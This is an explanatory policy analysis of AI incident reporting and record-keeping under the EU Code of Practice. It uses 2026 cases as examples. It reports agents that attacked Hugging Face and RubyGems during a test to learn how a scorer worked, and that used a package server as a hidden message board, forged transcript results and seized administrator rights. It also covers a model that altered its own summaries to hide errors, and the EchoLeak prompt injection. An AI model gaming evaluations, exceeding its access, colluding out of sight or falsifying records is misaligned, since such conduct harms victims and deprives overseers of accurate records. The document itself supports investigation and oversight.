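| US accident investigation, 49 USC 1154(b) | Not relevant, because the NTSB writes the report | Yes: the NTSB's report is not admissible in suits for damages | No |
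| California, SB 53 | No | Only against requests for public records | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | No |

None of these provisions protects the underlying facts. The waiver of penalties for American pilots comes closest, but it does not cover accidents.

The American rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 803.16, most resembles the Code's tenth recital, but it covers causation. Under this rule, a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused or contributed to the harm. The recital mentions only wrongdoing, so a signatory that wanted to dispute causation would have to rely on the wording of its own report. Congress gave hospitals more protection in 21 USC 360i, under which private parties in a civil suit can't use a hospital's mandatory report about a device unless the hospital knew that the report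 contained false information. Manufacturers, whose position is closer to that of AI companies, do not have this protection.

NIS2 is the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy and healthcare. Its notification clause is the nearest equivalent in binding EU law to the recital, and is almost as narrow. It covers only the "mere act" of notification, so a regulator may still act on the notification's contents.

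Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) has a stronger rule. An authority may use a company's own notification of a data breach to fine it for a regulatory offence only with the company's consent. The authority can still prove the breach from other evidence, though how far it may follow up leads from the notification is less clear. The rule covers notifications under the GDPR but not reports under the AI Act. If a chatbot leaked health records in Germany, one company might have to send both a protected notification to the data protection authority and an unprotected incident report to the AI Office.

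The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in 2022, gives the broadest protection to a report's contents. The report and any document the company created solely to prepare it cannot serve as evidence in court, and opponents cannot obtain them through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence. Opponents can still obtain system logs and engineers' emails, because the company created them for other purposes. Regulators may not base enforcement on information they have only from the report, unless they accept the report as meeting their own reporting rules. CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to report, because if a company fails to do so and the cybersecurity agency has to subpoena the information, the agency may pass it to regulators or prosecutors.

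The rule on accident investigations separates conclusions from facts. The NTSB's own report, including its finding on the probable cause, is not admissible in a suit for damages, but the agency's regulations let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. An equivalent rule for AI would make the timeline of an incident admissible but not the root cause analysis. This would suit AI incidents well, because companies are most tempted to leave out the assessments in a root cause analysis, and authorities most need those assessments in order to learn.

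California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but does not address their use as evidence. A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. The same maximum applies to a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. An honest incident report could reveal such a failure, so a developer might have to disclose one violation to avoid committing another. New York's similar law requires more detailed frameworks.

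Lawmakers can protect a compulsory report without giving up enforcement, as they did in CIRCIA, because the authority can still build a case from other records. But it may have to gather the same evidence again, and some of it may no longer exist. If the report is the only good account of an incident, a rule like CIRCIA's might prevent a justified fine.

### Reports and statements in civil lawsuits

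People harmed in an incident can sue whether or not a regulator acts. In American federal courts, a party's own statement is usually admissible against it under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), even if it concedes no fault. For example, a plaintiff could use the statement "Our model wrote the program," although it doesn't imply that the company was careless. A report can contain many such statements, often called admissions, without admitting wrongdoing.

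An American court can order a company to produce its own copy of a report. Article 78 does not prevent this, because it binds the authorities that receive information.

American law gives companies more protection when they make repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company later takes a measure that would have made the harm less likely, the injured party can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear that they would be used as evidence against them. If the warehouse company starts comparing requests across accounts, the warehouse's owner can't use this new check to prove that the company was careless earlier. He can use it to show that such a check was feasible, but only if the company disputes that.

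The rule does not usually cover the investigation that led to the repair. In a 1986 case about a helicopter crash, a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer's tests after the crash were not remedial measures, so the rule did not apply to them. By the same reasoning, an AI company could keep its incident report's description of a new safeguard out of evidence, but not the root cause analysis. State courts have their own rules, and California's does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the injured party doesn't have to prove fault.

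In Europe, an injured party usually has less access to a company's documents before trial, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive increases that access. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Because liability under the directive does not depend on fault, a report that admits no wrongdoing may still supply much of what the claimant needs by showing that the product caused the harm.

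The Orkem rule does not fill this gap. According to a case summary in Lexploria, a legal database, EU law does not require a national court to apply the rule when deciding whether to examine witnesses before a civil case. Any right to refuse must come from national law. A company may therefore be able to withhold from the Commission an answer that it has to give to a private opponent.

### What followed the disclosures of 2026

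Officials have so far only made inquiries. The contacts began when OpenAI and Anthropic informally briefed the Commission before going public. On 31 July 2026, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

It did so four weeks later, with the requests of 29 August. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool that the AI Office uses before formal proceedings. The requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received were probably part of this round, because they covered the same subjects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described those subjects in October as security, external evaluation and monitoring.

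The Commission may not be able to fine anyone over these incidents, because they happened during testing. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the Commission believes happened at Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A company that reported such an incident was never at risk of a fine for it under the Act if Scannell is right, but its report may have helped to start the case against it if the Commission is right.

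If the Commission opens the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources described in December, it must send each company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it. None of the briefings, requests or reported plans is a finding that either company broke the Act.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, says that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. The demands are compulsory but are not accusations. The US Constitution gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination, not even one as narrow as the Orkem rule. The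 disclosures may not have prompted the investigation, which Axios reported had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The intrusion has led to at least one lawsuit. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the intrusion violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The allegation is unproven, but the suit shows that a confidential reporting channel gives a company little protection once an incident is public. The plaintiff doesn't need OpenAI's report to the AI Office to show whose agents were involved, because OpenAI announced that itself in July.

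## How incident information is scattered, overwritten and lost

In July 2026, OpenAI was able to announce that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, because both companies still had matching records. Without those records, OpenAI might have had nothing to announce or to report to the AI Office. The tenth recital warns that information can be dispersed, overwritten, fragmented or lost, but doesn't explain how this happens.

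### The cockpit recorder of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

Aviation provides a simple example. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the crew landed about twenty minutes after take-off. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound. Nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so it had recorded over the emergency before NTSB investigators obtained it.

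The recorder had worked as designed, keeping only the most recent two hours. That is usually enough after a crash, because a crash cuts the power and stops the recording, but it is too short when the aircraft survives and the recorder keeps running. Most AI incidents resemble the second case, because the system that caused the harm keeps running and overwriting its logs.

The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a taxiway full of aircraft in San Francisco and the plane flew again before anyone saved the recording. In May 2024, four months after the Alaska accident, Congress required 25-hour recorders in newly built airliners and gave airlines until 2030 to refit the rest.

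The investigators also wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory nearly four months before the accident, which a longer recording would not have shown. Boeing had overwritten the security camera footage and could find no record of the work. Longer retention could have saved the footage, but not the record, because nobody had written one.

### Dispersed records

Suppose the user who wrecked the warehouse's cooling equipment had reached the model through a coding assistant built by another company. The model's provider would have his prompts and the model's outputs. The assistant's builder would have records of the files the assistant opened and the commands it ran. The effects would appear only in the cooling system's log at the warehouse. If a contractor had tested the model before release, the test settings might still be on the contractor's computers.

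Each of them would see something unremarkable. A request for code that controls a thermostat looks like ordinary work to the provider, and the event looks like a broken machine to the warehouse's owner. The provider can't order the others to hand over their logs unless a contract gives it that right.

Some records of an incident are held by unrelated third parties. Fortune (2026) describes traces of OpenAI's agents on sites that had nothing to do with their tasks, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that the agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI had little way of knowing in advance that it should ask Vanderbilt for its web statistics.

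Information can also be scattered within one company, without anyone putting it together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through Artifactory, a server OpenAI had set up to supply them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed agents using the server as a message board around 26 May, six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found the same thing, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

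### Overwritten records

Many computer logs work like the Alaska recorder. A program writes to files of limited total size and replaces the oldest entries when it runs out of room, which engineers call log rotation. The busier the system, the less time the log covers. A server that writes 1 gigabyte a day to a 20-gigabyte log keeps twenty days of entries. If a runaway agent causes ten times the normal traffic, the log covers only two days, and new entries can overwrite the ones that show how the incident began.

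Agents also tend to work on temporary machines that last minutes or hours, and any data not copied elsewhere disappears with the machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that involved many thousands of actions across a swarm of such short-lived environments.

The model and its safeguards also change. A provider may update the model without changing the product name, or adjust how suspicious a message must look before the screening program blocks it. If the warehouse company has changed that setting since the attack and kept no record of the earlier value, even a complete copy of the conversation won't show why the program let the attack through.

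Repairs can destroy evidence faster than routine operation does. Responders have to stop the harm first, which often means wiping machines. When OpenAI discovered the July incident, it reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, and Hugging Face rebuilt its own. Moderators of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune. Only the site's edit history preserved them.

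### Fragmented records

Even if every record survives, investigators may be unable to match them. To follow one event through several organisations' logs, they need an identifier that appears in all of them, such as a session number. If the provider identifies users by account, the assistant's builder by its own customer numbers and the warehouse by network address, nobody can tell which of millions of conversations led to the damage.

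Many research workloads at OpenAI shared one Artifactory credential, so a log entry showing that credential would identify the group of workloads but not the agent that had used it.

Agents act so quickly that a small difference between two organisations' clocks can obscure the order of events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. At that rate, if the clocks differ by a minute, an investigator could get the order of two or three actions wrong, including whether an agent read a warning before or after it acted.

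The record of a single long run can also become fragmented. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks the software replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary the model writes. A company that stores only the final state therefore has only the model's own account of those parts, which may be incomplete or false. One of OpenAI's disclosures in September concerned a model that had altered such summaries.

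When many agents share work, the reason for one agent's action may be in another agent's run. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that came from that agent. Someone reading only one of those nine runs would see an agent following a request, with no sign of the plan behind it.

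### Lost records

Providers also delete records on purpose, often to protect users' privacy. Under their published 2025 terms, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse of its API (the interface for software developers) for up to 30 days by default, and Google kept prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days. Approved business customers could arrange zero retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering, so only the customer might still have a copy.

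Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules. Such an exception helps only if a person or an automated system notices the problem at the time. Unflagged conversations are kept only for the short retention period, so they are the ones an investigator is most likely to be missing when a problem is discovered late.

Information is also lost when staff leave. An engineer may have switched off a safeguard for a good reason but explained it only in a conversation. If she has since left the company, the log records when the safeguard was switched off but not why, and whether the company was careless may depend on the reason.

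### Retention periods and discovery lag

How much a retention period protects depends on the discovery lag. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days, which means that an undiscovered incident is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. A record kept for r days is then still there on discovery with probability

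1 − e^(−r/60).

This gives 39% for 30 days and 95% for 180 days. But the recital, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, concerns information that could "directly or indirectly lead up to" an incident, and such information is older than the incident. A record made 20 days before the incident has already used up 20 days of its retention period by the time the incident happens.

| Retention period | Record from the day of the incident | Record from 20 days earlier |
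|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 0% |
| 30 days | 39% | 15% |
| 55 days | 60% | 44% |
| 90 days | 78% | 69% |
| 180 days | 95% | 93% |

In the warehouse case, the user spread his requests over a month. If the provider kept requests for 30 days, it would delete the first ones at about the time the cooling equipment failed, even if it learned of the attack within the hour.

Nobody has published an average lag for AI incidents, so the 60 days is an assumption. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack about a week after the attack ended. The lag in the Medicare case was longer, from June to August. In July, Anthropic reviewed stored test runs and found break-ins dating back to April.

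The share of records preserved also depends on how detection times are spread around the average. Suppose that half of all incidents come to light after 10 days on average and the other half after 110, so the overall average is still 60. Retention of 30 days then preserves 59% of the records instead of 39%, while 180 days preserves 90% instead of 95%. Short retention looks better on this assumption, but the records it loses are mainly those of slow, hidden incidents that nobody would understand without them.

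An investigation usually needs several records. If it needs five, and each independently has an 80% chance of surviving, the chance that all five survive is only 33% (0.8^5). For a 95% chance of having all five, each would need about a 99% chance of surviving.

The records' chances of survival are probably not independent, because a late discovery endangers all of them at once. If the company keeps all five for 97 days, each has an 80% chance of surviving on the 60-day assumption, and so does the whole set, because the records survive or disappear together. If it keeps four for 180 days and one for 30, the whole set has a 39% chance. When time is the only threat, the shortest retention period determines the set's chance of survival, so a company gains little by extending the others.

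Duplicates help against other kinds of loss. If two organisations each hold a copy of every record, and each copy has an independent 80% chance of surviving, there is a 96% chance that at least one copy of a given record survives and an 82% chance that the full set of records does.

### Why running the model again is no substitute

A company that has lost the record of a run may still have the model and could give it the same task again, but the new run may not match the original, partly because a model's outputs vary. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks one at random. Even with random selection turned off, small rounding differences can change a word, because the hardware may group calculations differently depending on what else it is processing. One different word early in a long run can lead an agent to take different actions.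 If each of 200 steps had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat in only about 13% of attempts.

Rare behaviour is particularly hard to reproduce. If a model does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, a hundred repetitions have only about a 10% chance of showing it. A company could run those repetitions, see nothing wrong and conclude that the victim was mistaken.

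The version of the model involved in an incident may also be unavailable. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model chiefly responsible for the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible safety measure, but it removed one way of checking what the model tends to do.

Conditions outside the model have also changed. Hugging Face has fixed the weaknesses that the agents exploited, and the hundreds of other agents whose messages influenced each run are gone. Repeating the attack on the real site would also be irresponsible.

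Repeating an evaluation can show how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily its models compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This result can help prevent similar incidents, but it doesn't establish what any agent did in July.

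### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, as the victim, began with the records from its own systems. Its monitoring software flagged the intrusion by connecting signals that would have looked like noise separately. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days it would have expected.

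Hugging Face could then tell what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched, but not whose agent it was or which model powered it. Much of its evidence came from outside its own systems. According to the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reconstructed the agent's actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

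OpenAI discovered its side of the incident separately, without realising that it was connected to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own servers. Investigators followed that activity to an account at an outside storage service, which the technical report calls Organization 1, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files there.

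When OpenAI passed these credentials to Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. The two inquiries became one because of these shared identifiers. The software developer Simon Willison compiled the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. His favourite detail, he writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

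A discovery lag of about a week is short, but it was partly luck. The 19 July alert concerned actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate.

The two sets of records also led to different conclusions about motive. From the attacker's actions, Hugging Face inferred that the agent had wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the main motive seemed to be to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's technical report nevertheless describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The motive matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better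 would not deter an agent that can already generate them.

### What the outside investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But on their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided a broader set for the third visit, and they revised their report considerably.

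Even the larger set was incomplete. When a temporary machine reset, the latest part of the agent's transcript disappeared, and an unknown share of the transcripts ended early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed these approximately and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

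They saw none of the messages from 26 June to 6 July, when agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh server on 6 July had erased the old board, and that they were missing no critical steps. In its technical report, published the same day as theirs, OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and the old data survived elsewhere. OpenAI also quotes a message from May in its report, so it evidently still had at least some of the old board.

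Some of the records may be unreliable because the agents tried to falsify them. They developed a way to make a transcript show a false result for a command, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain examples. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Those logs may differ from the transcripts it handed over, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

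Agents could have tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, because by 19 July they had obtained administrator rights over the servers that ran it. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletion and thought a significant change unlikely, but could not rule one out.

The last obstacle was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data and in one case invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found no sign of deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have noticed it. A company that preserves nearly all its records can therefore still be unable to review them reliably in the time available.

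### The RubyGems case

RubyGems, which hosts packages for the programming language Ruby, received more than 2,000 malicious packages on 11 and 12 May 2026, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The RubyGems maintainers closed registration for four days and described the attack publicly at the time, but nobody publicly connected it with OpenAI for four months.

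On 11 September the Nightingale Collective, the non-profit that had exposed the wiki incident, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. It had no access to OpenAI's records, so it relied on what the agents had left behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or as their author, and 1,397 mentioned a web service that the wiki agents had also used heavily. Names are easy to fake, so the similar methods are better evidence. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems.

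Most of the packages had a harmless purpose, fetching public documents from British local government websites, but they did it improperly by making the servers of a documentation site, RubyDoc.info, run the agents' code. On 12 May some agents also tried to steal users' API keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not discover until July. The theft could have worked only if a user with a particular software version logged in through the right server within an hour of the attempt. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but the researchers could not rule it out, and by July any logs that could settle the question were two months old.

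OpenAI confirmed only part of this account. Its spokesperson said that the agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and that the investigation would continue (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*). The statement covers the government documents but does not mention the attempt to steal keys, so OpenAI neither denied the attempt nor said it was unable to confirm it. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) still described the company as investigating on 15 September.

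The spokesperson did not say that OpenAI no longer had the logs. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives two possible reasons why OpenAI had not told RubyGems earlier. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it may have known about the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. He considers both bad, and the available facts do not show which is true.

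There is some evidence that the logs were not missing. OpenAI's technical report gives the time, to the minute, of a message that an agent left on Artifactory on 12 May, the day of the attempted key theft. It also describes a review of the models' reasoning in millions of past runs. So in August OpenAI still had some records from the week of 12 May, although those from the RubyGems runs may not have been among them.

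OpenAI may also have had the records but not searched them for this attack. It selected the first transcripts for the outside investigators by searching for terms such as Hugging Face's name and the weaknesses exploited there. A search like that would not find an attack on a different site two months earlier. Even complete OpenAI logs might not show whether the key theft succeeded, because the evidence could be with RubyGems or the user who owned the key.

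Knowing when OpenAI first connected its agents with the RubyGems attack would make it much easier to decide between Willison's explanations. The Code's five days would also run from that date if the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

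## What has to be recorded before an incident

The Code's deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, but Measure 9.2 does not require the company to report that date. The nine items in the European Commission's text of the measure cover the incident and the company's response. Someone has to keep a record to support each item, and some of those records must exist before the company knows anything is wrong.

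| Item in the report | Record it depends on | Who holds the record | Can someone make it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Logs with times; the victim's own records | Provider, product's builder, victim | The end usually, the start often only roughly |
| Harm and victims | Repair bills, medical files, statements | Victim, hospital, insurer, police | Mostly yes, except for the extent of a data theft |
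| Chain of events | Logs from every organisation involved | Provider, builder, victim, others | Mostly no |
| Model involved | A note of which version answered each request | Provider | No, if the logs give only a product name |
| Description of the material on the model's involvement | Prompts, outputs, reasoning, use of tools | Provider, builder | The description yes, the material no |
| The company's response | Notes of decisions and repairs | Provider | Yes, because the response comes later |
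| Recommendations to the authorities | The company's understanding of the cause | Provider | Yes, but they may be vague |
| Root cause analysis | Inputs, outputs and the state of the safeguards at the time | Provider, sometimes builder | The analysis yes, its evidence mostly no |
| Patterns and near misses | Monitoring data from before the incident | Provider | No, unless the original logs survive |

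The harm and the response do not have to be recorded in advance. The warehouse's owner will still have the bill for his new cooling equipment next year, and the provider can document its response as it happens. The sequence of events, the model's inputs and outputs, and the state of the safeguards are much harder to recover later. The tenth recital's "cannot" is therefore about right for five of the nine items and too strong for the other four.

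A company with poor records can still file a report that looks complete. One item requires only a description of the "material available", so a company that kept nothing can truthfully answer that there is none. Signatories also report only "to the best of their knowledge" and can note what they do not yet have. "Not yet" is accurate for an analysis that engineers are still writing, but a company that has deleted a log should say plainly that the log is gone.

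Commitment 9 also ties the resources for this work to the severity of the incident and the model's part in it, but developers have to decide what to record before they know either.

### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model once it is on the market and gives eleven examples of how. These include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, searching software repositories and public forums, logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and monitoring reasoning that users can't see.

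A signatory has to take these examples into account but does not have to use them all. The choice matters greatly for incident reports because few of the methods preserve the model's inputs and outputs. A provider that relied on surveys and bug bounties might learn a lot about its model's general behaviour and still have no record of a particular attack.

A provider that runs its own product on the model has to monitor the model inside that product. The measure does not require the same for products built by others, so it is weakest for cases like the warehouse attack, where the user reached the model through another company's coding assistant.

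It also gives little guidance on testing. The Code's glossary defines this monitoring as starting when a model goes on the market, but several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. However, Commitment 9 covers the model's whole life, and Measure 9.1 directs signatories to consider the same methods for tracking incidents. The sensible reading is that a company should monitor its test runs too. Measure 7.3 is another reason to store those runs, because it requires signatories to send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request.

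OpenAI, for example, monitors agents in use to check whether they are interpreting their instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when an agent transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. According to OpenAI, the monitor reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation. Because the agent doesn't wait for the check, it may finish a harmful action before the monitor flags it. A late flag still helps a later inquiry if it leads the company to keep the conversation longer.

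### Reports and traces from outside

Some incidents leave no sign that the provider would recognise as harm, so Measure 9.1 adds sources outside the company. Signatories must tell users, companies that build on the model and other third parties about direct reporting channels, "if available". The measure does not clearly require a company to create a channel, though Measure 3.5 lists anonymous channels and incident forms among its examples.

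The design of the complaint form matters because a complaint that "the assistant deleted my files last Tuesday" may match thousands of conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that OpenAI's feedback system lets users include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the right log.

Measure 9.1 also lists public incident databases, but they are better for noticing an incident than for explaining it. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives the period, the number of organisations affected, misconfigured test environments as the cause, and the company's response. It identifies the models only as "Claude" and includes none of their inputs or outputs. Ezell and colleagues find the same limit across such databases, which rely on news articles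 and voluntary submissions.

Sometimes the best evidence is on a website the company hasn't thought to check. The German wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE, before OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on it. Anyone watching the site would have noticed, but OpenAI had no particular reason to watch it. A log of the addresses its agents contacted would have shown an unusual amount of traffic to the wiki.

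### What an agent's log should contain

To connect the logs of the provider, the product's builder and the victim, the provider can attach a random identifier to each request and return it with the answer. The builder stores the identifier next to the command that its assistant runs, and the victim's log records the time and network address. If all three synchronise their clocks, an investigator can trace the damage back to the conversation. The Code doesn't require this, although Measure 5.1 mentions "model identifications" and incident monitoring tools for agents as possible safety measures.

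Ezell and colleagues derive the records an inquiry needs from the possible causes of an incident. The cause may be in the system, such as a missing filter, or in the context, such as a malicious web page. The agent may also make what they call a cognitive error, by overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out an action wrongly. They use the term for observable mistakes and don't claim that agents think like people.

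Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Hidden instructions in an incoming message could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The researchers could tell from public information that the filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

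They separate the records that belong in an incident report from those that developers and the companies deploying the agents should keep in case an investigator asks for them.

| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
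| System | Exact version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Training and design documents, lists of changes, arrangements for secure access to the model |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool allows, what access it needs | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Tool records are easy to neglect. If an agent buys the wrong product, a log of its text may not show what was already in the shopping cart. Some of this information is only on the user's computer, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share it voluntarily.

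The EchoLeak example shows which questions public information leaves open, but it can't show that full logs would answer them, because Ezell and colleagues had no such logs. The Hugging Face investigation is better evidence of what logs can add, because the agents' written reasoning pointed to a different motive from the one their actions had suggested.

However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. Summaries written by a model are riskier. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour* says that in one training exercise, a model at OpenAI wrote instructions into its task summaries to hide errors or invent missing information. A company that wants to know what happened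 has to keep the original text as well as the summary.

A more recent review, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), warns that collecting information doesn't reduce risk on its own. It distinguishes analyzing one incident from looking for patterns across many, and describes both as at an early stage for AI. The two need somewhat different records. Investigators of a single incident can work with a company's own log format, but an authority comparing fifty incidents needs the same fields in each.

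### Versions and decisions

One product name can cover many versions of a model, so Ezell and colleagues want a list of changes for every new version, covering the training data, the feedback and the surrounding software.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, which each seemed beneficial, may have caused the problem together. Nobody could have considered that explanation without a list of the changes.

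The Code requires some lists of this kind. A company must include a changelog with each update to its safety framework or to the model report it files with the AI Office. It generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it keeps a description of its safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model's release. But engineers may adjust a screening program many times between updates, so the company also needs a log that shows the setting on any given day.

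The reasons for decisions are harder to log than settings. Measure 10.1 asks signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in assessing and reducing risk. It allows them to keep this information in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks, although the tenth recital warns about this kind of dispersal. When someone switches off a safeguard, a short entry would be enough if it gave the engineer's name, the time, the reason, the person who approved it and the date when the safeguard should be back on.

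### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory doesn't have to report a near miss on its own, but if a related serious incident follows, data on near misses belong in the report. The signatory can supply those data only if it recorded near misses before the incident.

The definition is awkwardly broad. It might cover both a student who asks for malicious code out of curiosity and is refused, and an agent that needed only one password to get into a hospital's network. A company needs a narrower working rule. It could record every case in which only one safeguard prevented the harm, along with the date, the model version and the safeguard that worked.

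A count means little without a normal level to compare it with. Suppose a provider blocks an average of 5 serious attempts a month, then blocks 12 in one month. If attempts are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of 12 or more in a month is about 0.5%, so the provider should look for a cause. Without earlier counts, it couldn't tell whether 12 was unusual. A rise may also have a harmless explanation, such as more users or a better filter, so the provider should record those changes too.

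### Holding and keeping records

Commitment 9 does not mention a preservation hold, which is an order to stop routine deletion of records that may matter to an inquiry. Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar measure, in which companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. The extension works only if someone orders it before the logs are deleted.

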